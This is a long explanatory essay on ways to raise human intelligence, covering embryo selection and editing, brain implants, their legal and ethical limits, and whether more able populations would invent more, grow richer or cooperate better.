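Estimates differ on how much embryo selection could gain from common variants with unlimited data. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, assuming that these variants explain a third of the variance. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6 points, because a large study of siblings attributed only 14 per cent of the variance to common variants. It also notes that one person's score typically changes by about 8 points when they retake a test a month later, but those changes are noise and average out over many people, whereas a real gain of 6 points would not. The 6-point limit may also be too low. Van den Berg and colleagues report 19 to 21 per cent from family studies, which would allow a gain of a little over 7 points, and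 better tests or rare variants could raise it further.

*Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used theory, simulations and data from real families to estimate how much parents could gain by selecting embryos with the scores available at the time. The average gain was about 2.5 IQ points, but outcomes for individual children varied widely. The formula above gives the same average gain for a score that explains 4 per cent of the variance and a choice between five embryos.

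Later results are better, but the best come from Herasight, an American company that sells embryo screening. It tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank. Within families, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 0.355-standard-deviation increase on the short reasoning test. That implies a gain of about 5.8 IQ points for the highest-scoring of ten embryos. Herasight raised this figure to 7.4 by correcting for the test's unreliability. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability rather than a noisy test score, but it depends on an estimate of how noisy the test is. The company obtained a slightly lower result in 736 pairs of American children who had taken a longer set of tests.

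Herasight keeps part of its method secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the score. The company reports that its predictions are only about 12 per cent weaker within families than in the general population. In the Twins Early Development Study, which follows British twins, predictions of intelligence and school results were about 60 per cent stronger between families than within them. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* argues that predictions between families are still useful for many purposes, but says within-family prediction would be relevant for embryo selection. An independent test of the company's score in new families would settle much of the disagreement.

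Even with an average gain of 5 points, the result for any one child would depend a lot on chance. If the correlation between siblings' IQs is 0.45, a child chosen from ten embryos using a DNA score that explains 10 per cent of the variance would have about a 63 per cent chance of outscoring a sibling chosen at random. Height is easier to predict, but the predictions are still often wrong. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child predicted from DNA to be the tallest was the tallest in only seven of 28 real families. If each family had ten children, chance alone would have produced about three correct predictions. In five families, the child predicted to be the tallest was shorter than the family average.

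No one has yet shown that choosing embryos produces more intelligent children. The first baby from an embryo with a polygenic score was born in 2020. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the method experimental and says most of the data come from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), which tested risk scores for breast cancer, recommends against routinely choosing embryos by those scores alone.

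The effect on a whole population would be small for a long time. About 2.6 per cent of American babies are born through IVF. If each gained 5 points, their generation's average would rise by about 0.13 points, far less than the estimated effect of iodised salt. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of embryo selection alone over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

### Repeated selection

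Much larger gains would be possible if researchers could repeat the selection without waiting for children to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, they would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and use those to make the next set of embryos. A round might take months instead of 25 years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that, with perfect knowledge of the genes, five rounds of choosing the best of ten could add about 65 IQ points. With a genetic score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, simply adding the gains from each round gives about 26 points.

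Even that is probably too high. Every round of reproduction breaks some of the links between the variants in a score and the nearby variants that affect intelligence, so the score becomes less accurate. Selection also uses up some of the genetic variation. Unless researchers start with several couples, later embryos will be inbred, which would expose harmful mutations.

EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* names making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Japanese researchers produced healthy mouse pups from eggs made this way in 2016, but human eggs have proved much harder to make. Cells also pick up mutations while they grow in a dish, and several rounds of selection would give mutations more time to accumulate.

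### Editing many variants at once

Editing could give an embryo variants that neither parent has. Peter Visscher and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2025 that such editing might become possible for traits that depend on many genes. They calculated that changing about ten well-chosen variants per disease could make several common diseases, including type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease, far rarer among people with edited genomes. They modelled diseases and their risk factors but did not model intelligence.

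Raising intelligence would take many more edits because each variant has such a small effect. A variant that explains 0.02 per cent of the differences in IQ, and whose two versions are equally common, changes IQ by about 0.3 points per copy. Gaining 15 points would therefore take about 50 successful edits if researchers knew exactly which variants mattered, and about 100 if only half of the chosen variants had a real effect. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, the chance of making 100 edits without any would be about 37 per cent.

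In a reply to Visscher and colleagues, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argued that geneticists often don't know which variants cause a disease, that the same variants affect other traits, and that no current method can safely make so many changes to an embryo. Experiments support the last point. When Zuccaro and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut one gene in human embryos in 2020, the embryos often lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer methods change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, which should reduce this danger. Researchers have also produced pigs with 69 edits, but 59 of those disabled copies of similar viral sequences. The pig researchers edited cells and then cloned them, so they could discard the failures before creating an embryo.

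Visscher and colleagues accept that editing is not yet safe enough, and argue for discussing it before it becomes so. Their predictions for small numbers of edits stay closer to known human genomes than the calculation that gives an IQ of 1,600. But results for ten variants that protect against heart disease are weak evidence of what a hundred changes would do to a developing brain.

### Connecting the brain to a computer

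Brain implants have so far restored lost abilities. In 2024 Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent of the words correct. He could hold a conversation at about 32 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 for ordinary speech. Implants from the company Neuralink have let paralysed people control a computer cursor by thought.

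These devices are valuable to people who can't speak or move, but a healthy person already has a faster connection to a computer through their eyes, voice and fingers. To raise intelligence, an implant would have to do part of the thinking or make the brain itself work better. The closest evidence concerns memory. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, in a small group of people with epilepsy. When they stimulated it with patterns based on each person's successful recall, memory scores improved by about 35 per cent. The patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had poor memories, so the result might not apply to healthy people. A healthy person would also have to risk bleeding or infection from brain surgery for an uncertain benefit.

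### What does the law allow?

Rules on choosing embryos differ greatly between countries. No US federal law forbids parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a company that offered selection for cognitive ability, education and household income. British clinics may screen embryos only to prevent serious disease, as Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explained when Karavani's study appeared. The *Guardian* reported in 2025 that some British patients were getting round this rule by sending their embryos' genetic data to Herasight.

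Governments are much stricter about editing embryos that will become children. In 2020 Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, and none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do it. The only known births from edited embryos followed an experiment by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who edited them to try to make the children resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

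### Safety and ethical objections

Selecting embryos for intelligence might increase the risk of other conditions. AFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Karavani worked, notes that some variants linked to high IQ are also linked to anorexia. Suppose the genetic correlation between the two is 0.1, both traits have a heritability of 50 per cent, and 1 per cent of people develop anorexia. Choosing an embryo for 5 extra IQ points would then raise that child's risk to about 1.1 per cent. Many parents would accept that increase, but after five rounds of selection the risk would reach about 1.6 per cent, and other unwanted effects would also have grown. Herasight looked for links between its score and 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable ones. This is reassuring for a single round, but it doesn't cover disorders that begin in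 adulthood.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* describes a stranger result from a UK Biobank study of parents and children, in which variants that seemed to raise a child's own score tended to go with lower scores in the child when only the parents carried them. Taken literally, this would mean people chosen as embryos for high intelligence might raise children who did slightly worse. According to the essay, it is more likely that something is distorting the genetic data, which would still be a good reason not to rely too heavily on genetic scores.

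Embryo screening also raises concerns about fairness. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* warns that scores work best for people who resemble those in the original studies, most of whom had European ancestry. Herasight found that its score was about a third less effective among African American children. IVF is also expensive, so wealthy families would probably benefit first. Supporters reply that many useful technologies start out expensive and that governments could pay for access. Subsidies can't make a score equally accurate for everyone, though. That would require much more data from other populations. Iodised salt has neither problem, since it costs a few pennies per person a year and helps the most deprived people most.

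Some people object that a child can't consent to genetic selection. Defenders answer that no child consents to their genes. Choosing a different embryo would also have produced a different child, so it is hard to say that selection wronged the child who was born. This second defence doesn't work for editing, because the embryo would have developed into roughly the same person without it. A mistake in editing could harm someone who might have been healthy, and their descendants could inherit the error.

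Disability advocates worry that choosing against low intelligence treats people with intellectual disabilities as less valuable. The history of eugenics strengthens that worry, since governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people in the twentieth century, many of them because officials judged them unintelligent. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, one of Visscher's co-authors, argues that parents have a moral reason to choose the child they expect to have the best life, but that the state should not force them to. Leaving the decision to parents avoids the worst abuses of the past, but parents may still feel pressure to choose as others do.

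Others think it is wrong to interfere with the natural level of human intelligence. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this view in 2006. They ask people who think raising everyone's intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who rejects both changes should explain why the present level is best. Evidence of an evolutionary equilibrium would not be enough, because it would show only that this level was best for leaving descendants in the past. A person could still reasonably oppose a particular enhancement because it was dangerous, unfair or hard to undo.

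## Would a more intelligent population discover more and grow richer?

Many people who want to raise intelligence hope it would speed up discovery and make everyone richer. The likely effect depends on whose intelligence rises. Embryo selection would at first add a few exceptionally able children to an otherwise unchanged population, while iodine and cleaner air raise the average. Repeated selection, if it ever worked, might produce people more able than anyone who has ever lived, and the evidence about talented people or rising averages may not apply to them.

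### How a higher average changes the extremes

A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. About 0.135 per cent of people have an IQ above 145, which is three standard deviations above average. If everyone gained 15 points, that share would rise to 2.28 per cent, about 17 times as many people, because everyone who used to score above 130 would now pass 145. The number above 160 would grow about 43-fold, from about 320 to 13,500 in a country of 10 million.

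| Change (scores on the old scale) | Share above 145 | Share above 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| Average rises by 5 points | 0.38% | 0.012% |
| Average rises by 15 points | 2.28% | 0.135% |
| Average rises by 15 points, standard deviation falls to 12 | 0.62% | 0.009% |

The last row matters because the best-supported ways to raise intelligence mostly help people who are missing something. They raise the bottom of the distribution more than the top, which narrows it. If the average rose by 15 points while the standard deviation fell from 15 to 12, the share of people scoring above 160 would only triple. A programme that helped only people with below-average scores could raise the average without adding anyone at the top.

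### Do exceptionally able people discover more?

Some psychologists have argued that ability stops mattering for creative work beyond a threshold, often put at an IQ of about 120. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research and found little consistent evidence for such a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and they disagreed about where it was.

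The best evidence against a threshold comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Children of about 12 who had scored in the top 3 per cent on a school test took the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for people four or five years older. The SAT distinguished among these children, for whom ordinary school tests were too easy. The researchers followed them into adulthood and also tracked a group of graduate students from leading science and engineering departments (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*).

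About 1 per cent of American adults hold a patent. Among people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children, 14.5 per cent held one by their mid-thirties. The figure for the graduate students was 26.6 per cent, but they had already chosen careers in which patents are common. About 25 per cent of the children in the top 1 in 100 later earned a doctorate, compared with more than 50 per cent of the strongest mathematicians in the top 1 in 10,000.

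Differences in ability also mattered within the top 1 per cent, whose IQs run from about 137 to over 200. People in the top quarter of this group in maths were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn a patent or get tenure at a leading university. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tests whether high scores helped only by getting people into better courses, comparing 1,586 of the participants with others who had the same level of degree. At every degree level, the share with a patent or scientific publication still rose with the score at age 13.

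A second group gave similar results. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) compared 320 people from the original study with 259 from a Duke University talent search, all in the top 1 in 10,000. Fifteen per cent of those from the original study and 9 per cent of the Duke group held patents.

These children had entered a talent search, and many took fast-paced courses as a result. Their parents were probably also more educated and ambitious than most. The study therefore can't show how much an ordinary child would achieve if someone raised their score. Even in this group, about 85 per cent had no patent. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015) followed up people from the top 1 per cent after 40 years, and only 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university.

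Specific abilities matter as well as general ability. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who were also tested on spatial ability, such as imagining how a shape looks from another angle. Among the 160 who had published research or obtained a patent by age 48, maths and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the differences in the kind of work they produced, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.5 per cent. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman used a mostly verbal test to choose gifted children for a study, and turned down Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

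In the general population, the link between intelligence and achievement looks much weaker. Wai and Brown cite a combined analysis that found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement, and 0.19 for achievement in science. Most of this research relied on people's own accounts of their achievements, which probably made the correlations too low.

#### Inventors in Finland

Finland tests young men's reasoning during military service, which gives economists scores for a large part of the population. *Living the American Dream in Finland*, a preliminary draft by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), links these scores to census and patent records. People's own education accounted for 81.7 per cent of the variation the study could explain in who became an inventor, and IQ for 16.8 per cent.

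A high IQ score helps people get into engineering courses, and the analysis counts that part of the benefit under education. Schooling also raises scores, so some of what the analysis counts under IQ may come from school. The results therefore don't show that education matters five times as much as intelligence. In a 2017 version of the research, the team compared brothers of similar age and found that higher scores still went with a greater chance of becoming an inventor, so family background alone doesn't explain the link.

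Family background still matters a great deal to who becomes an inventor. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, studied 1.45 million Finns and found that much of the link between parents' income and their children's chance of inventing comes from the parents' education. Greater opportunity can also increase invention without any change in ability. In 2016 Toivanen and Väänänen estimated that three new technical universities had raised the number of US patents granted to Finnish inventors by about 20 per cent.

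### From able individuals to an abler population

From the evidence on individuals, we can roughly estimate how many more inventors a population with higher average ability would produce. Suppose that ability, interests, opportunities and luck add up to a total that follows a bell curve, and that the 1 per cent of people with the highest totals obtain a patent. If the correlation between ability and this total is 0.2, close to the figure for the general population, people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability have about a 6 per cent chance of a patent. Stanley's study found a 14.5 per cent chance for this group, which would require a correlation of about 0.33.

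If everyone's ability rose by 15 points and the threshold for a patent stayed the same, the share of people who pass it would rise from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent with the lower correlation, or 2.3 per cent with the higher one. The number of inventors would roughly double, which is far less than the 17-fold or 43-fold increases in the number of people at the top of the IQ scale. Extremely able people invent more often, but they are so rare that only about one inventor in 75 has an IQ above 145, even with the higher correlation of 0.33.

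This estimate counts every inventor equally, but a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. If those discoveries depend more on ability, the total value of discoveries would more than double. Stanley's participants include the mathematician Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal at 31. Perhaps only people like him can solve certain problems, and for those problems the 43-fold increase would be the better guide.

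On the other hand, the estimate assumes that ability causes the whole correlation and that more able people don't compete for the same successes. Some of the successes in Stanley's study can't become more common. If the whole population gained 15 points, there would be no more jobs at the top 50 universities, and 5 per cent of people would still have incomes in the top 5 per cent. Two people can't patent the same invention either, and researchers often arrive at the same idea at about the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

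Simultaneous discovery also makes it hard to judge how much a few extra geniuses would add. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites an estimate that about 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the measles vaccine. That estimate includes every life saved, as if nobody else would ever have made the same discoveries. A fairer estimate would count only the lives saved in the years before someone else would have made each discovery.

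Studies of leading scientists who died unexpectedly give some evidence of what one exceptional person adds to research. In 2010 Azoulay and colleagues found that after such a death, the output of the scientist's co-authors fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. In 2019 they found that outsiders began publishing about 8 per cent more in the scientist's field, often with highly cited work. An outstanding scientist seems to make close colleagues more productive but may discourage newcomers with different ideas.

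Many able people also never get the chance to invent. In 2019 Bell and colleagues linked American patent records to tax data and, for some children, to school test scores. Children who did well in maths at about age eight were much more likely to become inventors, but mainly if their parents were well off. The team calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. That increase is larger than the rough estimate for 15 more IQ points, but just as hypothetical, because nobody knows how to equalise those rates.

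### Are countries with higher test scores richer because of them?

The economist Garett Jones argues in his 2015 book *Hive Mind* that a country's average ability affects a person's income more than their own ability does. Within a country, each extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent higher pay, while across countries, each extra point of average IQ goes with roughly 6 per cent higher output per person. If both relationships were causal, a 15-point gain would raise one worker's pay by about 16 per cent, but the same gain for everyone would make the country about 2.4 times as rich.

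One of Jones's explanations is that workers depend on one another's accuracy. A product might take ten steps, each done by a different worker, and fail if any step goes wrong. If every worker gets their step right 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent of the products work. Raising one worker's accuracy to 98 per cent increases the number of working products by 3 per cent, but raising all ten workers' accuracy to that level increases it by 36 per cent. Jones also thinks that more intelligent populations save more and cooperate better.

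This mechanism is plausible, but the international data are poor. Many comparisons rely on figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen collected. Their 2002 book gave an average IQ for 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. The figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities. In 2010 Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 82 by British standards, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Wicherts and colleagues also doubted that the tests measured the same ability there as in Britain.

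International school tests are more reliable, although they measure children's knowledge as well as their reasoning. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries whose scores were one standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points faster per year between 1960 and 2000. Over 40 years, that difference would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. But many of the scores came from late in the period, so growth could have raised them. In 2017, Komatsu and Rappleye compared scores with growth in the years that followed and found a much weaker relationship.

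Wealth can raise test scores, since rich countries can pay for schools, iodised salt and lead-free petrol. Good government could also improve both schools and the economy. The division of Korea shows how much institutions can matter on their own. North and South had the same people and culture in 1945, but the South's income per person is now more than 20 times the North's by most estimates. China's income per person has risen more than twentyfold since its economic reforms began in 1978, far more than any plausible change in ability could explain.

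Some researchers think the most able few matter more than the average. *Improving Gifted Talent Development* repeats a claim that the most able 5 per cent of a country's population have a disproportionate influence on its innovation and GDP. That comparison has the same problem, because rich countries are also better at educating their most able children. The international evidence is consistent with a large benefit from higher average ability, but it doesn't establish whether 15 more points would raise income by 16 per cent or by 140 per cent.

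### Did rising test scores speed up discovery?

Psychologists call the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. This rise is the nearest thing to an experiment in raising a whole population's intelligence. If the entire distribution had moved up by 3 points a decade for 70 years, the average would have risen by 21 points, and about 41 times as many people would have scored above 145 by the original standard.

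Dutch conscripts gained about 20 IQ points on one reasoning test between 1952 and 1982, which should have increased the share of people with IQs above 150 more than 50-fold. Flynn argued in 1987 that if intelligence had risen that much, the Netherlands should have been having an unmistakable cultural renaissance, but nobody seemed to have noticed one. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly related to intelligence.

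Economic growth hasn't obviously surged either. Economists measure technical progress by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. According to the economist Robert Gordon, it grew by about 1.9 per cent a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970, but has since grown at about a third of that rate. Test scores kept rising for decades after the slowdown began.

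#### Were the gains in general ability?

If people had simply become more intelligent, scores should have risen most on tests that depend most on general cognitive ability. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) tested this using data from 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took up to three versions of the same IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by about 3 points a decade. But on eight of the test's eleven parts, the gains didn't match what a rise in general ability alone would have produced. Vocabulary and general knowledge rose less than expected, while tasks such as putting pictures in order rose more.

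The mismatches were mostly small to moderate, and a simpler version of the analysis still found a gain of about 3 points a decade in the general factor. But that version didn't fit the data well, so it can't establish how much of the gain was general. Giangrande and colleagues reject the view that uneven gains are "hollow". They argue that iodine deficiency also doesn't lower every ability in proportion to the general factor, yet nobody dismisses that harm as unreal.

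Abilities may also have become more specialised. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compares samples of Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018. Their scores rose, but the correlations between different abilities weakened, perhaps because education and technology increasingly reward people for being good at particular things. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* finds that people from different generations can reach the same score in different ways, so equal scores needn't mean equal ability. Someone who grew up with puzzles and diagrams may be better at spotting the pattern in a row of shapes without being better at running a farm or designing an engine.

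#### Could a surge have gone unnoticed?

The gains may have been too small among the highest scorers to increase discovery much. Teasdale and Owen reported in 1989 that Danish conscripts' scores had risen mainly at the lower end of the scale. But Wai and Putallaz found in 2011 that scores had also been rising among the top 5 per cent of American students, especially in maths, so this explanation doesn't apply everywhere.

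We should also expect a smaller surge than Flynn did. In the simple model of inventors, a 21-point rise at most triples the number of inventors, and the increase is smaller if part of the gain wasn't in general ability. A threefold increase over 70 years would be easy to miss, because research has grown far more than that for other reasons. American research effort is more than 20 times what it was in the 1930s. Discovery might well have slowed sooner if test scores hadn't risen.

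Intelligence test scores have started to fall in some places, so researchers may soon be able to study how a decline affects discovery and growth. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a decline in reasoning among German students. Most of those students are still too young to have had much effect on research.

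### What else limits discovery?

If discovery grows harder as knowledge advances, a more intelligent population may have to spend much of its extra ability keeping up the old pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that research effort had risen sharply in many industries while research productivity had fallen sharply. For decades, the number of components on a computer chip has doubled about every two years (Moore's Law). Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economics writer Matt Clancy reviews further evidence that improvements in many fields require more and more research.

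Part of this decline could come from a drop in researchers' average ability. If the most able people become researchers first, expanding a field 18-fold means hiring less able ones. But Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so less able researchers add less to this estimate if they earn less. Lower average ability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline.

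The figures for computer chips show what doubling every researcher's productivity might achieve. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling required about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. At that rate, the number needed doubles with every five doublings of density. Researchers who were twice as productive could therefore get five doublings, or about ten years, ahead, after which density would grow at its old pace again.

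The gain would be smaller in the economy as a whole. Estimates for the United States imply that each doubling of total factor productivity makes further progress about eight times as hard. Because difficulty rises with roughly the cube of productivity, twice as much effective research would raise productivity by about 26 per cent in the long run (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). That would be worth trillions of dollars a year, but it would be a one-off gain and would not make growth permanently faster.

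#### Thinking and experiments

Research also needs experiments, and thinking faster does not make cells grow faster. Suppose that a share a of the time needed for each discovery goes on thinking and the rest on experiments, one after the other. If T is the speed of thinking and E the speed of experiments, both starting at 1, then

discoveries per year = 1 / (a/T + (1 − a)/E)

If thinking and experiments take equal time, doubling the speed of thinking raises the rate of discovery by a third, and infinitely fast thinking only doubles it. If experiments take 90 per cent of the time, doubling the speed of thinking adds 5 per cent and infinitely fast thinking adds 11 per cent. Economists call inputs like these complements, because more of one adds little without more of the other.

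Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but nobody detected them until 2015, because that required lasers and mirrors that could measure a change in length far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Institutions can cause long delays too. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, but the British navy didn't issue lemon juice to all its sailors until 1795.

Machines and buildings are a more temporary bottleneck. In a standard economic model, doubling effective labour while capital stays the same raises output by about 59 per cent. As people save and invest some of the extra income, capital catches up and output eventually doubles.

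#### Better thinkers can choose better experiments

The formula treats the speed of experiments as fixed, but better thinking can reduce the number of experiments a discovery needs. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If researchers could choose candidates well enough to halve the number of trials needed for each success, the same laboratories and patients would produce twice as many drugs. When experiments take 90 per cent of the time, halving the time spent thinking raises the rate of discovery by only about 5 per cent. Halving the number of experiments as well would double the rate.

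There is evidence that better choices can have effects this large. In 2024 Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in human trials if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. But researchers got the genetic evidence from costly studies of hundreds of thousands of people, and even much smarter researchers could not have produced it without the data.

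Better thinkers can also invent better instruments. Sequencing a human genome cost about 100 million dollars in 2001 and less than a thousand dollars 20 years later, which allowed experiments that nobody could afford before. But some experiments are hard to speed up. Testing whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 70 takes 20 years, unless someone discovers an early sign of the disease that predicts the result.

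More intelligence would therefore probably help most in fields where people can test ideas quickly and cheaply. Mathematicians need little equipment, so doubling their productivity might nearly double their output. In medicine and much of engineering, the benefit would depend on how many experiments better judgement could make unnecessary.

### Minds beyond the human range

Stanley's study found no sign that the benefits of ability run out among the most able 1 in 10,000, but it can't show what happens far above that level. Some participants got the highest possible SAT score before they were 13, so even this test couldn't fully separate them. Extending the trend to someone 20 standard deviations above average would be guesswork. In the model of inventors, such a person would be almost certain to get a patent, but the model doesn't predict how important the invention would be.

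Extra thinking helps very little with some problems. If a game offers 30 choices at each move, a player who checks every possibility can look only about two-thirds of a move further ahead by thinking ten times as fast. Despite enormous growth in computing power, weather forecasts have improved by only about one day per decade, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere keep growing. Economies and wars may be unpredictable for similar reasons, in which case a mind far beyond ours might forecast them only slightly better than we do.

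People usually solve hard problems by considering only a few promising possibilities. A strong chess player ignores most legal moves, and a good mathematician sees which approaches are worth trying. If greater intelligence mainly improves this kind of judgement, its benefits could keep growing even where faster thinking has little effect.

Comparison with other apes suggests that greater numbers can't make up for some differences in ability. A million chimpanzees could not design a radio telescope, however long they worked together. Chimpanzees also accumulate very little knowledge from one generation to the next, so we can't attribute the whole gap to intelligence. Humans can write things down, teach one another and use computers, so we may eventually be able to make any discovery that a more intelligent mind could. But some discoveries that would take such a mind a year might take us centuries.

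## Would a more intelligent population be safer and better governed?

A population that discovers more is not necessarily safer or better governed, because people can use their intelligence to help others or to take advantage of them. Natural selection favours either use if it leaves the intelligent person with more descendants. An equilibrium for human intelligence could therefore be above or below the level best for everyone.

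### Private and shared benefits

In the toy model of fitness, selection stops at an ability of a/c, where the benefit to a person of slightly more ability equals the harm. If half of the benefit comes from contests for status or mates, one person's gain in those contests is another's loss. These gains and losses cancel out, so the best level for the group is a/(2c), half the level that evolution reaches. If instead each person's ability benefits other people as much as its owner, for example through inventions that anyone can copy, the best level for the group is 2a/c, twice the level that evolution reaches.

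In *Intelligence as a bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, PhilGoetz (2012) suggested that intelligence may be like pollution, which benefits the polluter at society's expense. He based this on a simulation in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), in which populations of 50 simple artificial neural networks evolved for 50,000 generations while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate both do well, but each would do better by defecting while the other cooperates. Networks with more nodes could use more complicated strategies, but every node lowered their fitness.

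Complicated strategies often favoured still more complicated ones that could beat them. When the networks were larger, the players cooperated less on average, though the correlation was only −0.23. In a second game, where cooperators share in the benefits of their own effort, cooperation rose negligibly with network size. PhilGoetz thought the graphs showed that cooperation fell on average in both games.

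The simulation is weak evidence about people. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes in a network, which limits how complicated its behaviour can be but doesn't ensure good decisions. Larger networks also produced both the highest levels of cooperation and some of the lowest. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes newer simulations in which players inferred one another's beliefs and desires and cooperated with those who seemed similar to them. Cooperation emerged, so the effect of intelligence may depend on what players use it for.

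Commenters on the post pointed out that the game has no inventions, which are the main way intelligent people benefit strangers. Gwern argued that human data make intelligence look more like vaccination, which protects other people too.

PhilGoetz also suggested that intelligence might have stopped rising at the point where more of it would harm society. Another commenter objected that this assumes selection between groups is stronger than selection between individuals. If someone's extra intelligence harms only other people, individual selection will keep increasing intelligence.

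### Do more intelligent groups cooperate better?

Experiments with people give a more favourable picture than the simulation. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016; journal version 2019) reports several related experiments with 792 students. In the main one, students took a test of visual reasoning and came back two days later to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. The researchers had put high and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why.

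Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. A player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 2 units in that round, but if the partner never cooperated again, the defector earned at least 23 units less in every later round than if both had kept cooperating.

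The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. As the session went on, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the high scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among the low scorers. The low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, and these small lapses added up as partners responded to them. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it.

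Kindness alone doesn't explain the high scorers' cooperation, because when the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session. Shorter matches make cooperation harder. If every player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects, the share of partners who must cooperate for cooperating to earn more than defecting rises from 16 per cent in the longer matches to 38 per cent in the shorter ones.

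The gap between the groups also disappeared in games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain. Intelligence therefore seems to help mainly when people have to give up a small immediate gain to protect a larger one later. Many political problems require this trade-off, including keeping to a treaty, sharing a fishery and paying taxes.

But these players were students playing for small sums, and their cooperation harmed nobody outside the game. Two companies that keep their prices high are also cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. A more intelligent population might be better at maintaining both treaties and cartels.

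### Would voters agree more?

Small improvements in voters' judgement could greatly improve their collective decisions. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 51 per cent chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 58 per cent of the time. Raising each person's chance to 55 per cent makes the majority right 84 per cent of the time. But if most voters share a bias, their mistakes no longer cancel out.

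Voters also have little personal reason to correct a political bias. One vote almost never decides an election, so a mistaken belief about gun laws does little harm to the person who holds it, but disagreeing with friends can seriously damage those friendships. An intelligent person might therefore use their ability to defend their side's view.

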